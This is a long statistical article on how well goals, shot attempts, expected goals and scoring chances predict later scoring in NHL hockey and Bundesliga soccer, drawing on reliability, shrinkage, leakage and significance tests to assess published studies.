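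The expected-goals column has a higher ρ than attempts but a lower reliability, because weighting shots brings the total closer to scoring but also makes it depend more on a few valuable shots. In the invented game between Red and Blue, Red's 32 unblocked attempts were worth 2.4 expected goals, and half of that came from four close-range shots. If the number of shots of each kind varies independently by luck, the chance spread of Red's expected goals is 28 percent of the total, compared with 18 percent for a plain count of 32 attempts. Weighting therefore improves the forecast only if the gain in ρ outweighs the extra noise. It does here, with expected goals scoring 0.48 and the plain count 0.41. If weighting had raised ρ only to 0.72, expected goals would have scored 0.39, below the plain count.

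### More games favor goals

More games raise reliability but not ρ. So ρ² × r for attempts can never exceed 0.7², or 0.49, while for goals it keeps rising toward 1.

| Games observed | Goals | Shot attempts | Expected goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | **0.28** | 0.27 |
| 41 | 0.36 | 0.41 | **0.48** |
| 82 | 0.53 | 0.45 | **0.55** |
| 164 | **0.69** | 0.47 | 0.59 |

With these figures, attempts are the best predictor for about the first 12 games, expected goals from then until about game 90, and goals after that. Goals overtake attempts at about game 55. Changing the invented spreads would change these numbers but not the order. Whenever ρ is below 1 and the lasting levels stay the same, past outcomes eventually become the best predictor.

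Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, derived the same trade-off for online experiments at Google. They define a proxy's quality as its correlation with the true effect on the long-term outcome, which equals ρ × √r_X. Noise shrinks as an experiment includes more users, so in larger experiments it matters less that a proxy has little noise and more that it follows the long-term outcome closely. They concluded that no proxy is best for every experiment. The formula isn't specific to sports or websites, so it also applies to graded scores on AI tests.

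### The ceiling on R²

Even a forecaster who knew every team's lasting scoring level exactly could not predict the luck in the later games. Squaring the correlation formula gives

R² = ρ² × r_X × r_later

With perfect knowledge, ρ and r_X are both 1, so R² can't exceed r_later, the reliability of the later outcome. In the example, that ceiling is 0.36 for goals over 41 later games. Past goals reach an R² of 0.13, attempts 0.15 and expected goals 0.17. Out of a possible 0.36, expected goals therefore capture nearly half of what anyone could predict.

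The ceiling also changes during a season. The next table uses the same illustrative figures to predict each team's goals over the rest of an 82-game season.

| Games played | Games left | Ceiling | Goals | Shot attempts | Expected goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 41 | 41 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 70 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Hockey Graphs' *Adjusted Possession Measures* (2014) charted real predictions of this kind and found that every measure did badly early in the season, when the samples were too small to tell the teams apart, and again late in the season, when too few games were left for the better teams to show their quality.

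After 70 games, the three R² values in the table differ by less than 0.02, a gap that a test on about 30 teams would be unlikely to detect. Objective NHL's *Loose Ends Part I Predictive Validity* (2011) found that shot attempts with the score tied were only marginally better predictors than goal ratio in samples of 60 games or more. The gap may have narrowed because goal ratio became more reliable over more games, as the rule implies. But at most 22 games remained in those seasons, which limits how well any predictor could do, so the predictors would have scored similarly even if one was much better.

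### Noise and its limits in German soccer

Heuer and Rubner measured every term in the formula using Bundesliga data from the 1995-96 to 2010-11 seasons. They predicted each team's goal difference in the last 17 matches of a season from the first 17. Their proxy was the difference in scoring chances, which journalists at the sports magazine *kicker* had counted.

| Predictor from the first 17 matches | Correlation with later goal difference | R² |
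|---|---|---|
| Goal difference | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Difference in scoring chances | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Perfect knowledge of team strength | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Goal difference in the later matches had a lasting variance of 0.21 and a single-match chance variance of 2.95, so its reliability over 17 matches was 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 2.95 ÷ 17), or about 0.55. The reliability for scoring chances was about 0.76.

Dividing the observed correlation of 0.65 by √(0.76 × 0.55), the square root of the product of these reliabilities, gives an estimate of 1.00 for ρ. This means the lasting difference in chances was almost perfectly correlated with the lasting difference in goals, and neither shifted noticeably between the halves of the season. Chances measured the same thing as goals, with less noise. Heuer and Rubner calculated that 10 matches of chances were as informative as about 21 matches of goals. If ρ is 1, goals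 would never predict better than chances, though their disadvantage would shrink as matches accumulated.

The result is surprising because teams seemed to differ greatly in finishing, converting from about 15 to 35 percent of their chances over a season. To find out how much of this was skill, Heuer and Rubner extrapolated the variance to an endless season, as they had with goal difference. *Optimizing the Prediction Process* (Heuer and Rubner, 2014), the later, peer-reviewed version of the work, put the lasting variance at 0.0002 out of a one-season total of 0.0012, which means about five-sixths of the variation in finishing was luck.

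This evidence relies on journalists' judgment, which is a weakness. Heuer and Rubner acknowledge that this judgment may influence the chance counts, but they take the counts' predictive success as a sign that the subjective part is small. If a journalist tended to record a chance whenever a goal went in, some of the luck in goals would enter the chance counts. That would make the counts noisier, so this bias cannot easily explain why they predicted better in separate matches.

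Someone who guessed an average result for every team would typically miss each team's goal difference over the last 17 matches by about 10.5 goals. Using goals from the first half of the season cuts the miss to about 8.7, and using chances instead cuts it to about 8.0. The ceiling on accuracy is a miss of 7.1 goals, because doing better would require predicting luck. Heuer and Rubner call the range below 7.1 "no man's land".

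### Shrinkage toward the average

A team far above average has usually been both good and lucky, and only the good part will last. The best forecast therefore moves the observed figure toward the average, a correction that statisticians call shrinkage:

forecast = average + reliability × (observed − average)

In the hockey example, a team that scored 108 goals in 41 games was 20 above the average of 88. Because the reliability is 0.36, we should expect the team to score about 7 more than average in the next 41 games, or 95.

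A forecast from attempts needs less shrinkage than one from goals, because attempts contain less luck. But it also needs a factor for relevance and another, 8 ÷ 6, to convert the talent spread of attempts into that of goals. A team 10 percent above average in attempts should therefore expect to score 0.7 × 0.84 × (8 ÷ 6) × 10, or about 8 percent, more goals than average.

The 2014-15 Arizona Coyotes, for example, had terrible shooting and save percentages and finished so low that they received the third pick in the player draft. JFresh notes that their share of shots got even worse the next season, but their percentages recovered toward average and they finished with a record just below even. Gramacy and his co-authors build shrinkage into their model of individual players, pulling every player's estimated effect toward zero and leaving a large effect only where the data justify it. Without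 shrinkage, the model would assign large effects to players who had hardly played.

Comparisons between predictors can be unfair if they leave out shrinkage, which means moving each forecast toward the average. The forecaster who repeated the first round's number of heads did badly partly because he didn't shrink his guess all the way to the average. R² avoids this problem because fitting a straight line to the data shrinks the forecasts from each predictor.

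### Combining measures

A forecaster can combine goals and attempts. Attempts measure most of what a team creates with little noise, while goals add noisy information about finishing and goaltending. In the 41-game example, the best weighted combination accounts for about 53 percent of the variation in lasting scoring levels, compared with 41 percent for attempts alone and 36 percent for goals alone. The calculation allows for lucky extra attempts, which tend to bring lucky extra goals.

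Older data can also help. In the Bundesliga, scoring chances from the whole previous season correlated with goal difference in the second half of the current season as strongly as first-half goals did, at 0.56. Adding the previous season's chances to first-half chances reduced the typical error in a team's estimated strength from 0.22 to 0.19 goals per match. Heuer and Rubner (2014) found that adding the logarithm of the market value of a team's players reduced the error by a further 0.02. After four matches, the best weight for the previous season's chances was about four times the weight for the current season's, but by 12 matches the two were about equal.

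A measure adds little if others already contain the same information. Franks and colleagues therefore calculate an "independence" score, the fraction of a statistic's variation that other statistics can't explain. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose weights for measures much as an investor would for assets in a portfolio, where buying two assets that always rise and fall together does little to reduce risk.

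A combination with ideal weights never does worse than its best component. But analysts have to estimate the weights from limited data, and many weights fitted to a few teams will partly fit luck. Shrinkage helps here as well. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies (2026)* found that methods that shrink the weights on many proxies did better, both in theory and on data, than the common practice of picking the proxies most correlated with the outcome.

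### Where the assumptions fail

A team's underlying strength changes as it trades players, loses them to injury and replaces its coaches. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, estimated the strength of NHL teams week by week from betting odds over about a decade. The spread among teams was 0.246 on their scale, and a team that far above average would beat an average team 56 percent of the time on neutral ice. The typical shift in one week was 0.053, but 14 weeks of independent shifts would add up to about 0.2, almost as much as the spread among teams. Between seasons, teams kept on average 54 percent of their distance from the league average. Some of the weekly shifts may reflect bettors changing their minds about teams that had not changed.

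Such changes lower the correlation of every past measure with future goals. If they affect attempts and goals equally, the better predictor over a given set of games stays the better one. But goals can overtake attempts only over a long run of games, and the team may have changed greatly since the oldest of those games. The 164-game row in the table above therefore overstates how well goals predict. Changes can also affect one measure more than the other. If a team trades away its best finisher, its past goals become misleading, while its past attempts may remain a good guide.

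**Tactics depend on the score.** Good teams' attempts understate their quality because those teams are often ahead. Playing more games does not remove this distortion, which lowers ρ in the formula but leaves reliability high.

One remedy is to count only attempts made while the score is tied or close. This makes the data more relevant but discards most of it. Objective NHL calculated that even-strength play with the score tied makes up less than 30 percent of a typical game. Hockey Graphs found that counts from close games predicted worse than raw counts of all attempts. Score-adjusted counts of all attempts also predicted better than the close-game counts.

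**Errors can repeat.** Scorekeeper bias recurs at every home game, so it appears in both halves of the season, and a split-half test counts it as a lasting difference between teams. This raises the measured reliability of attempts but lowers ρ, because the bias is unrelated to goals. An uneven schedule can have a similar effect if a team faces the same weak opponents in both halves.

**Attempts come in bursts.** The square-root formula treats each of the 1,480 attempts as independent, but one spell of pressure may produce several within seconds. When that happens, luck affects the total more than the formula assumes, so the true reliability of attempts is lower than 0.84. In the example, attempts would no longer predict better than goals at 41 games if their reliability fell below about 0.74.

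## What counts as a fair test of a process metric?

A fair test measures how well a process metric does what people use it for, such as forecasting goals. Analysts often report other tests, which are easier to run. The table orders four common tests from least to most relevant to forecasting. Evaluators of AI systems can apply the same four tests to a graded score.

| Test | Method | What a good result shows |
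|---|---|---|
| Fit to single shots | Compare each shot's probability with what happened (AUC, log loss) | The model separates dangerous shots from harmless ones |
| Repeatability | Correlate the metric with itself in other games | Lasting differences are large compared with luck |
| Prediction | Correlate the metric with goals in other games | The metric contains information about future scoring |
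| Incremental value | Add the metric to a forecast that already uses simpler measures | The simpler measures lack some of that information |

A metric can pass any of the first three and still fail the next one down.

### Fit to single shots

Macdonald and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 25 coefficients to shots from three seasons, 2008-09 to 2010-11. Besides the usual inputs, they included how long the shooter and the other skaters had been on the ice. The AUC was 0.764, about the same as that of Bacon's boosted trees years later. They describe no separate set of shots for testing, so they probably calculated the AUC on the same shots they used to fit the model. With so few coefficients and so many shots, this is unlikely to have raised the AUC much.

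Even an excellent AUC would not show that the weights help to compare teams. Suppose a quarter of every team's shots come from close range and score 20 percent of the time, while the rest come from far out and score 2 percent of the time. A model that assigns each shot its scoring rate has an AUC of 0.78. But each team's expected goals are then 0.065 times its number of shots, so the weighted and unweighted totals rank the teams identically. The weights matter only if teams differ in the mix of shots they take or allow, and if those differences last.

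The goaltending results suggest that some of these differences do not last. Macdonald and his co-authors calculated an expected save percentage, based only on shot difficulty, for each goaltender who faced at least 1,000 shots. This percentage was not very consistent from one half of the games to the other. They also cite the analyst Gabriel Desjardins, who found that teams have little if any control over the distance of the shots they allow. A model can therefore rate single shots well and still produce a team statistic that is barely consistent from one set of games to another.

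### Repeatability

A metric may fail to repeat because it contains a lot of luck or because the thing it measures has changed. Franks and colleagues separate these causes with two scores, which they calculated for 40 NHL player statistics recorded since 2000. Discrimination is the fraction of the variation among players within one season that reflects real differences. Stability is the fraction of the remaining variation, after the luck has been taken out, that lasts from season to season. If P is the variance of players' long-run levels, Q the variance of their real changes between seasons and C the variance due to chance, then

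discrimination = (P + Q) ÷ (P + Q + C)

stability = P ÷ (P + Q)

These formulas leave out changes that affect the whole league. Multiplying the two scores gives P ÷ (P + Q + C), the expected correlation between one season and the next. A correlation of 0.6 could come from a discrimination of 0.6 and perfect stability, in which case more games per season would raise it. It could also come from a discrimination of 0.8 and a stability of 0.75, in which case it could not exceed 0.75 however long the season. Free-throw percentage in basketball is very stable but discriminates poorly within a season.

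In hockey, plus-minus (the goals a player's team scores while he is on the ice, minus those it allows) discriminated poorly between players because goals are so rare. Corsi statistics scored higher than Fenwick statistics on both discrimination and stability. Hits, blocked shots and shots on goal were among the best on both, but partly because they reflect what type of player someone is. Franks and his co-authors therefore advise recalculating discrimination and stability within the group that a decision concerns, such as defensemen alone.

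Takeaways scored highest on the third measure, independence, among the five hockey statistics that Franks and his co-authors charted, because the other 39 statistics together explained only 27 percent of the variation in takeaways. None of the three scores depends on goals or wins, so even a player's birthplace zip code would score perfectly on all three. They therefore suggest adding relevance as a fourth criterion and warn that Fenwick might predict team performance better than Corsi even though it is less reliable.

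### How to split the games

Tests of repeatability and prediction both need two separate sets of games. Psychologists also have to choose how to split the trials of a reaction-time task, and *Methods to split cognitive task data for estimating split-half reliability* (Pronk, Molenaar and colleagues, 2021) reviews what each method controls for. The table applies the same reasoning to a hockey season.

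| Split | What it controls for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First half and second half | Neither change over time nor the luck of one split | Trades, injuries and new coaches lower the correlation |
| Odd-numbered and even-numbered games | Gradual change, which affects both sets about equally | A pattern in the schedule may line up with the split |
| Many random halves, averaged | Gradual change and the luck of any one split | Errors that recur all season still count as lasting differences |

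If a team alternated home and away games, for example, an odd/even split would put all its home games in one set. Pronk and his co-authors found this kind of problem in a task that alternated two types of trial. Splitting the home games and away games separately avoids the problem by putting the same number of home games in each set.

Averaging many random splits reduces the effect of an unlucky one. *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* tested the methods on simulated data, where the true reliability is known, and found the average more accurate than a single odd/even split. In the same simulations, the method that Pronk and his co-authors had recommended, which draws each set at random with replacement, strongly overestimated reliability. This is probably because the same trial can land in both sets, so the sets share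 some of the same luck. If all teams in a season were equally good, the method would give a reliability of about 0.5, when the right answer is 0.

Each half contains only half the games, so the correlation between halves understates the reliability of a whole season. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

whole-season reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.36 between halves becomes 0.53 for the season, the same figures as for goals in the earlier hockey example.

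For forecasting, the split by date is better despite its faults, because it uses only the information a forecaster would have. A general manager in January has only the earlier games, and trades and injuries may change the team afterward. An odd/even test uses games from March to "predict" games from November. It shows whether two measures reflect the same lasting quality, but it overstates how well either would forecast if teams change during the season.

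### Away games only

Macdonald and his co-authors used odd-numbered games to predict even-numbered ones, at five-on-five, and counted only away games to limit scorekeeper bias.

In October 2011, Columbus and Dallas played each other twice in four days. The home team had more even-strength shots both times, Dallas by 16 and Columbus by 23. Luck, tactics and home advantage may explain much of that swing, but scorekeeping may have contributed too. Schuckers and Macdonald estimated that New Jersey's arena recorded blocked shots at 54 percent of the league's rate and Montreal's at 127 percent. For missed shots, Chicago and New Jersey were both at about 60 percent of the league's rate. Shots on goal varied least, and shares such as CF% were relatively unaffected because a scorekeeper who misses events usually misses them for both teams.

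The weighted-shots study compared rates per 60 minutes rather than shares, so these differences could have badly distorted its results. If an arena records 20 percent too few attempts, the home team's recorded rate falls by about 10 percent in both odd and even games, which is more than the 6 percent talent spread assumed in the earlier example.

Recorded distances affect estimates for goaltenders in a similar way. By the model's estimate, Henrik Lundqvist of the New York Rangers prevented 120 goals over the three seasons, far more than anyone else. Only 30 of those came in away games, where he faced almost half his shots. The other 90 came in home games, most of them at Madison Square Garden, where Ryder had found the distance bias "brutal". In away games alone, Boston's Tim Thomas led with 43.

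Leaving out home games removes most of this bias but also half the data, so each set has 20 or 21 away games from an 82-game season.

### Prediction and incremental value

Weighted shots per 60 minutes were much more repeatable than goals per 60 minutes, but no more repeatable than plain shots on goal, Fenwick or Corsi. Macdonald and his co-authors also found no evidence that weighted shots predicted a team's goals in the other games any better than those counts did. The same held for goals allowed, and for individual forwards and defensemen. The model had separated goals from non-goals well, but its weights did not visibly improve predictions of goals in other games, which is the test that matters most for forecasting.

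The result was slightly more favorable for goaltenders. Save percentage adjusted for shot difficulty was slightly more consistent than ordinary save percentage and slightly better at predicting later save percentage. None of the differences was statistically significant, so luck alone could easily have produced them. Another correlation in the goaltender analysis fell to −0.02 when the analysts removed a single data point.

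They concluded that teams could reasonably use weighted shots alongside the traditional counts but not in place of them. Their team results cannot confirm the first half of that advice, because they correlated each measure with later goals separately. To test incremental value, an analyst fits a forecast with the simpler measures, adds the new one and records how much R² rises on games that neither fit used. With two predictors, the combined R² in the data used for fitting is

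R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with later goals and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Here are three invented cases in which a plain shot count already predicts later goals.

| Correlation of count with later goals | Correlation of new metric with later goals | Correlation between the two | R² of count alone | R² of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
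| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The metric in the top row predicts later goals quite well but adds nothing to the forecast, because the count already contains all its useful information. The metric in the bottom row is a much weaker predictor but improves the forecast because it measures something different. An analyst who ranks metrics only by their separate R² values may therefore keep the redundant one and discard the useful one.

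### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the outcome gets into the predictor, making the predictor look more accurate in a test than it could be in a real forecast. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gathers reviews of machine-learning research from 17 scientific fields. Together, the reviews identify errors affecting 329 papers, and every review reported leakage.

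Suppose a modeler adds the location of the next faceoff to an expected-goals model's inputs. Play restarts at center ice after every goal but seldom after other shots, so the model learns to give almost every goal a probability near 1 and almost every other shot a probability near 0. Its AUC is close to perfect, but a team's expected goals are now practically its actual goals, luck included. In the earlier 41-game example, this leak would lower the R² for later goals from 0.17 to 0.13, the same as for past goals, so there would be no reason to use the metric instead of past goals.

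Real leaks are usually less obvious. HockeyViz's guess at who made the pass was one, since the league names the passer only on goals. Another occurs when a modeler estimates the weights from the games the metric is supposed to predict. This does little harm if the model has a few league-wide coefficients for distance and angle, but it could do a lot if the model also has a coefficient for each team or shooter. The safe procedure is to fix the formula before the test games begin and use only inputs that were known when each shot was taken.

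The target can also include games used to calculate the predictor. For example, an analyst might use the first 41 games to predict goals over the whole season. The next table shows the effect of this overlap, using the earlier illustrative figures for goals and attempts and assuming that a lucky extra attempt has the usual chance of producing a goal.

| Goals to be predicted from the first 41 games | R² of past goals | R² of shot attempts |
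|---|---|---|
| Last 41 games | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| All 82 games | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| The same first 41 games | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Shot attempts predict future games better than goals do, but goals are much the better predictor when the target includes games already played. When first-half goals are used to predict the full season's total, R² is (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is the correlation between goals in the two halves of the season. Even if every team were equally good and r were 0, first-half goals would appear to explain half the variation in the total.

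### A paper that favored goals

Rob Found concluded in *The Sport Journal* that goal-based measures consistently predicted team success better than shot-based ones. He compared 14 season statistics from 2005-06 to 2014-15 with each team's winning percentage, which he defined as its share of available standings points, excluding shootouts. Goal difference ranked first and shot difference sixth.

The statistics and winning percentages in this ranking come from the same seasons, and so the same games. Goals decide those games, so goal difference was bound to do well, as in the bottom row of the table above. The ranking shows that goals explain past results better than shots do, which nobody disputes, but it is not evidence about later games. His comparison of players, which relates their teams' goals and shots while they were on the ice to team winning percentage, has the same problem.

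Found also tested his formulas on 2015-16, a season he had withheld when fitting them. His formula for goals was

winning percentage = 0.5517 + 0.1811 × goal difference

According to his description, he applied the formulas to data from 2015-16 and compared the results with that season's winning percentages. Withholding a season tests whether the numbers 0.5517 and 0.1811 still hold, but not whether early goals predict later wins, because the goal difference in the formula comes from the same games whose results it is supposed to predict.

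The published test statistics imply an R² of about 0.31 for goals and 0.11 for shots. The figure for goals is strangely low, since a team's goal difference over a season normally correlates much more strongly with its points. Perhaps the predictors came from other games after all, but the article never says so.

Even if it were a true forecast, the comparison would be inconclusive. In Found's study, the goal formula's predictions were significantly correlated with winning (P < 0.005) and the shot formula's were not (P = 0.077). One significant and one nonsignificant correlation do not show that the two differ, and Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, describe inferring a difference this way as a common fallacy. An analyst has to test the difference itself. For 30 teams, a standard test would give a t of about 1.4 if the two formulas' predictions correlated with each other at 0.5, and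 about 1.8 if they correlated at 0.7. Both are below the 2.05 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

He also found, in a result more relevant to forecasting, that teams' shooting and save percentages over ten seasons differed by more than chance would explain. This agrees with JFresh's finding that these percentages reflect a little lasting skill.

### Thirty teams are not many

The NHL had 30 teams in every season these two studies used, so each season provides only 30 pairs of earlier and later results, however many shots went into them. Suppose a metric's correlation with later goals is 0.50 in the data, for an R² of 0.25. The table gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result.

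| Seasons | Team-seasons | 95 percent interval for R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.11 to 0.41 |
| 8 | 240 | 0.16 to 0.35 |

A comparison of two metrics on the same teams is more precise than these intervals suggest. A lucky run in the later games spoils the forecasts from both, so much of the error cancels out. Tests for such cases take this into account by using the correlation between the predictors. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compares ten of them, including Williams' test:

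t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) ÷ (2D + E)]

D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

Here n is the number of team-seasons, and E is a small correction that hardly matters when the predictors are closely related. Suppose that expected goals correlate with later goals at 0.50, shot counts at 0.45, and the two with each other at 0.90. R² would then be 0.25 for expected goals and 0.20 for shot counts, which would be a valuable improvement. But with three seasons of data, t is only about 1.2, and significance requires about 2. Reaching that would take about 240 team-seasons, or eight seasons. Even then, the test would miss a true difference of this size about half the time by chance, and an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 16 seasons.

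These calculations treat every team-season as independent. Teams keep part of their strength from one year to the next, so real data contain somewhat less information than the same number of independent team-seasons would. Repeated random splits do not add information, because they rearrange the same games. The 2015 Hockey Graphs study of expected goals was also limited by the number of teams.

Macdonald and his co-authors could therefore easily have missed a real benefit from weighting shots. With 20 games in each set, the earlier illustrative figures give an R² of 0.076 for attempts and 0.081 for expected goals. If the sets combined away games from all three seasons, the gap would grow to about 0.04, still too small to detect with only 30 teams. Their data are much stronger evidence against a large advantage for weighted shots over plain counts than against a small one.

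## Do expected goals beat goals and shot counts in hockey?

Analysts have found fairly consistently that expected goals predict a team's later goals better than its past goals do. They disagree about whether expected goals also predict better than shot counts. One test found that expected goals did much better than Corsi, which counts shot attempts, and another found the two about equal. The result of the most influential test may be due to a measure of shooting talent that most public models leave out.

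### A different model with the same name

Brian Macdonald, who led the weighted-shots study, also presented a model called "expected goals" at the 2012 MIT Sloan Sports Analytics Conference. It forecast a team's scoring rate from several of the team's totals, rather than estimating the chance that a single shot would score.

Macdonald explained the idea on the blog Arctic Ice Hockey. He doubted that Corsi's equal weights for shots on goal, misses and blocked shots were best, so he fitted a regression that used the three counts from a team's odd-numbered games to predict its goals in the even-numbered ones. The best weights were 4 for a shot on goal, 1 for a miss and 2 for a block. He then offered the regression many other team statistics, and misses and blocks dropped out. The final formula, with every figure per 60 minutes at even strength, was

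expected goals = −1.34 + 0.31 × goals + 0.03 × shots + 0.03 × hits taken − 0.03 × hits given + 0.04 × faceoffs

Hits may help the formula predict goals because players are usually hit while their team has the puck. In one example, Atlanta scored 1.89 goals per 60 minutes in half of its 2010-11 games. The formula forecast 2.21 for the other half, and the team scored 2.31.

Macdonald fitted the model to the three seasons from 2007-08 to 2009-10 and tested it on 2010-11, according to a passage of the paper quoted in WikiEducator's *Sport Informatics and Analytics/Performance Monitoring/Expected Goals*. He split the games into odd and even ones because midseason trades and injuries would have distorted a split by date. The model's expected goals in one half of the games had a correlation of about 0.55 with goals in the other half (R² of 0.31), compared with about 0.37 for both Corsi and Fenwick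 (R² of 0.14).

This gain is large, but it does not show that weighting shots helps. Past goals are one of the formula's inputs, so the result mainly supports combining goals with other counts. Macdonald and colleagues weighted individual shots in the same year and found no visible gain over plain counts. The two methods share a name, which has caused confusion. For example, Evolving-Hockey credits the Sloan model, in its history of these models, with introducing a larger audience to the question of how likely a given shot is to score.

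### The test that made expected goals popular

Sprigings and Toumi published their model on Hockey Graphs in October 2015 under the screen names DTMAboutHeart and asmean. They estimated a scoring chance for each unblocked shot at even strength and then multiplied it by a measure of the shooter's talent. Their data ran from 2007-08 to 2014-15 without the shortened 2012-13 season, which gave them 30 teams over seven seasons, or 210 team-seasons. The test had five steps:

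1. Draw a number of games at random from each team's season and put the remaining games in a second group.
2. Calculate the measure, such as a team's share of expected goals, in the first group and its share of goals in the second.
3. Correlate the two across all 210 team-seasons.
4. Repeat the draw 1,000 times and average the correlations.
5. Do the same for 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 70 games, and for each rival measure.

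With 20 games in the first group, expected goals predicted about as well as goals and score-adjusted Corsi. With more games, it predicted clearly better than both, and its typical error was smaller too. For individual players, expected goals predicted best from 10 games on. That analysis covered about 1,000 player-seasons from players who dressed for at least 80 games.

One of the authors told a reader that score-adjusted Corsi had peaked at an R² of about 0.3, after 20 to 30 games. This fits Hockey Graphs' *25 games in what does the corsi say* (2016), which found that Corsi best predicts future winning percentage after about 25 games. A figure from the most predictive number of games is not comparable with one from a 41-game split.

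In a second test, Sprigings and Toumi predicted end-of-season figures. Those figures include the games in the first group, so a measure can score well partly by describing the past. The random splits are better evidence, although they are easier than a real forecast because they mix games from autumn and spring.

The reader who had questioned the Corsi figures thought that, for teams, expected goals seemed to predict only slightly better than Corsi, a far smaller gap than Corsi's lead over goals. If so, most of the improvement over past goals came from counting shots rather than weighting them.

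### The shooter multiplier

Each shot's value in this model depends partly on who took it. For a forward, the multiplier is

multiplier = [(goals + 375 × league average) ÷ (shots + 375)] ÷ league average

where the league average is the shooting percentage of all forwards. Adding 375 average shots to a player's record is a form of shrinkage. Sprigings and Toumi chose that number because forwards' shooting percentages began to stabilize there, and they used 275 for defensemen.

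Suppose the league average shooting percentage is 9 percent and a forward scores 25 goals on 200 shots, or 12.5 percent. Without shrinkage, his multiplier would be 1.39. The formula lowers his shooting percentage to (25 + 33.75) ÷ 575, or 10.2 percent, and his multiplier to 1.14.

The original version took these goals and shots from the season being tested. This is a form of leakage, because that season includes the games whose goals the model is supposed to predict. Suppose the same forward scored 5 goals on 100 shots in the first group of games and 20 on 100 in the second. His multiplier would be 0.91 based on the first group alone and 1.14 based on the full season. Using the full season makes each of his earlier shots worth 25 percent more, only because it counts goals he had not yet scored.

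Sprigings and Toumi later replaced the in-season figures with an average of earlier seasons, so a multiplier for 2016 would use data from 2014 and 2015. They reported that this increased expected goals' lead over Corsi and goals. This is surprising because removing a leak usually makes a measure look worse. Two seasons contain more shots than one and give a steadier estimate of talent, which may have more than made up for the lost information. Either way, the leak cannot have been the only reason for the lead.

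Readers raised another problem, which the correction did not solve. A player's shooting percentage depends on where he shoots from as well as how well he shoots. For example, a forward might take all 200 of his shots from close range and score 30 goals, the same number average shooters would score from there. His 15 percent is well above the league's 9 percent, so he gets a multiplier of 1.23, which counts his good locations twice and raises his expected goals from 30 to 37. Noel avoids this by comparing a player's goals with his expected goals rather than with his shots.

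In the comments below the article, a reader asked how the results would change if the model left out shooting talent. The author replied that, as far as he could recall, expected goals would then be "about on par with Corsi", but said he had not really explored the question. If he is right, the best-known evidence that expected goals beat shot counts does not apply to models that ignore the shooter, as most public models do.

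Another early model, published by Emmanuel Perry on his website Corsica, offers similar evidence. The model left out shooting talent. Perry helped Pension Plan Puppets, a Toronto Maple Leafs blog, with its guide to expected goals. The blog wrote that his model had not proved predictive for teams, though it did predict individual scoring, and recommended Corsi for team forecasts. But in 2018, Drag Like Pull listed Perry's model among those that improved on Corsi. The two sources may refer to different versions, because Perry replaced his original model in the summer of 2017.

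Talent could matter this much here, even though it barely improves predictions of single shots, because a small effect on each shot can add up over a team's season. If a team's shooters score 4 percent more often than average, an 8 percent chance becomes 8.3 percent, which hardly changes the ranking of shots. Over half a season, the team gains three or four goals on an average of 88. That is half of the talent spread assumed in the earlier example. Noel cites the 2015 multiplier as a case where talent barely improves single-shot predictions, although Sprigings and Toumi's article reports only forecasting tests.

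### Attack and defense

In 2018, Drag Like Pull tested a simpler way to account for shot quality. The website Natural Stat Trick counts "scoring chances", which are attempts from a defined area in front of the net, and "high-danger chances", which come from a smaller area. Each count in effect weights attempts inside its area as 1 and all others as 0.

The test covered all 30 teams in the four seasons from 2013-14 to 2016-17, or 120 team-seasons. Drag Like Pull used five-on-five data from the first 41 games to predict goals in the last 41. He adjusted every count for the score and home ice, except goals. He also predicted goals scored and goals allowed separately, which he had not seen other hockey writers try. The table gives R² for each forecast.

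| Measure in first 41 games | Share of later goals | Later goals scored per 60 minutes | Later goals allowed per 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi | 0.231 | 0.111 | **0.269** |
| Scoring chances | **0.274** | **0.161** | 0.192 |
| High-danger chances | 0.197 | 0.119 | 0.101 |

Scoring chances best predicted the overall share of goals, but only because they were better at predicting goals scored. Corsi was clearly better at predicting goals allowed.

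Drag Like Pull's explanation is that players have considerable influence over the quality of their own shots but much less over the quality of their opponents'. Accounting for shot location therefore brings the shot count closer to a team's lasting scoring level on attack. On defense, shot locations are mostly luck, so leaving out distant shots discards data for little gain. This agrees with Desjardins' finding that teams have little control over the distance of the shots they allow.

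High-danger chances did worst overall, although they come from the places where shots score most often. They are the rarest of the three kinds of event, and their counts were the least consistent from one half of the season to the other. Drag Like Pull advised against using them at all.

The overall advantage of scoring chances could easily be luck. If scoring chances and Corsi had a correlation of 0.9, Williams' test would give a t of about 1.2, below the roughly 2 needed for significance. The t would be about 1.8 for goals scored and 2.3 for goals allowed. The reversal between attack and defense is therefore better supported than the overall ranking, but it still needs to be tested on other seasons.

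If the pattern holds, an expected-goals share is a compromise, because it weights shots by quality at both ends of the ice when doing so may help only on attack. Drag Like Pull suggested a statistic that weights shot quality more heavily on attack than on defense, but did not build one. An analyst could try it by using a team's expected goals and its opponents' shot attempts as separate predictors, then checking the forecast on later seasons.

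### Similar seasons, different answers

In 2018 Drag Like Pull thought expected goals might slightly out-predict scoring chances, but preferred scoring chances because they are simpler. According to Bacon, he later found that score-adjusted Corsi predicted second-half goals better overall than expected goals did, and concluded that fans and analysts should go back to judging teams by shot attempts.

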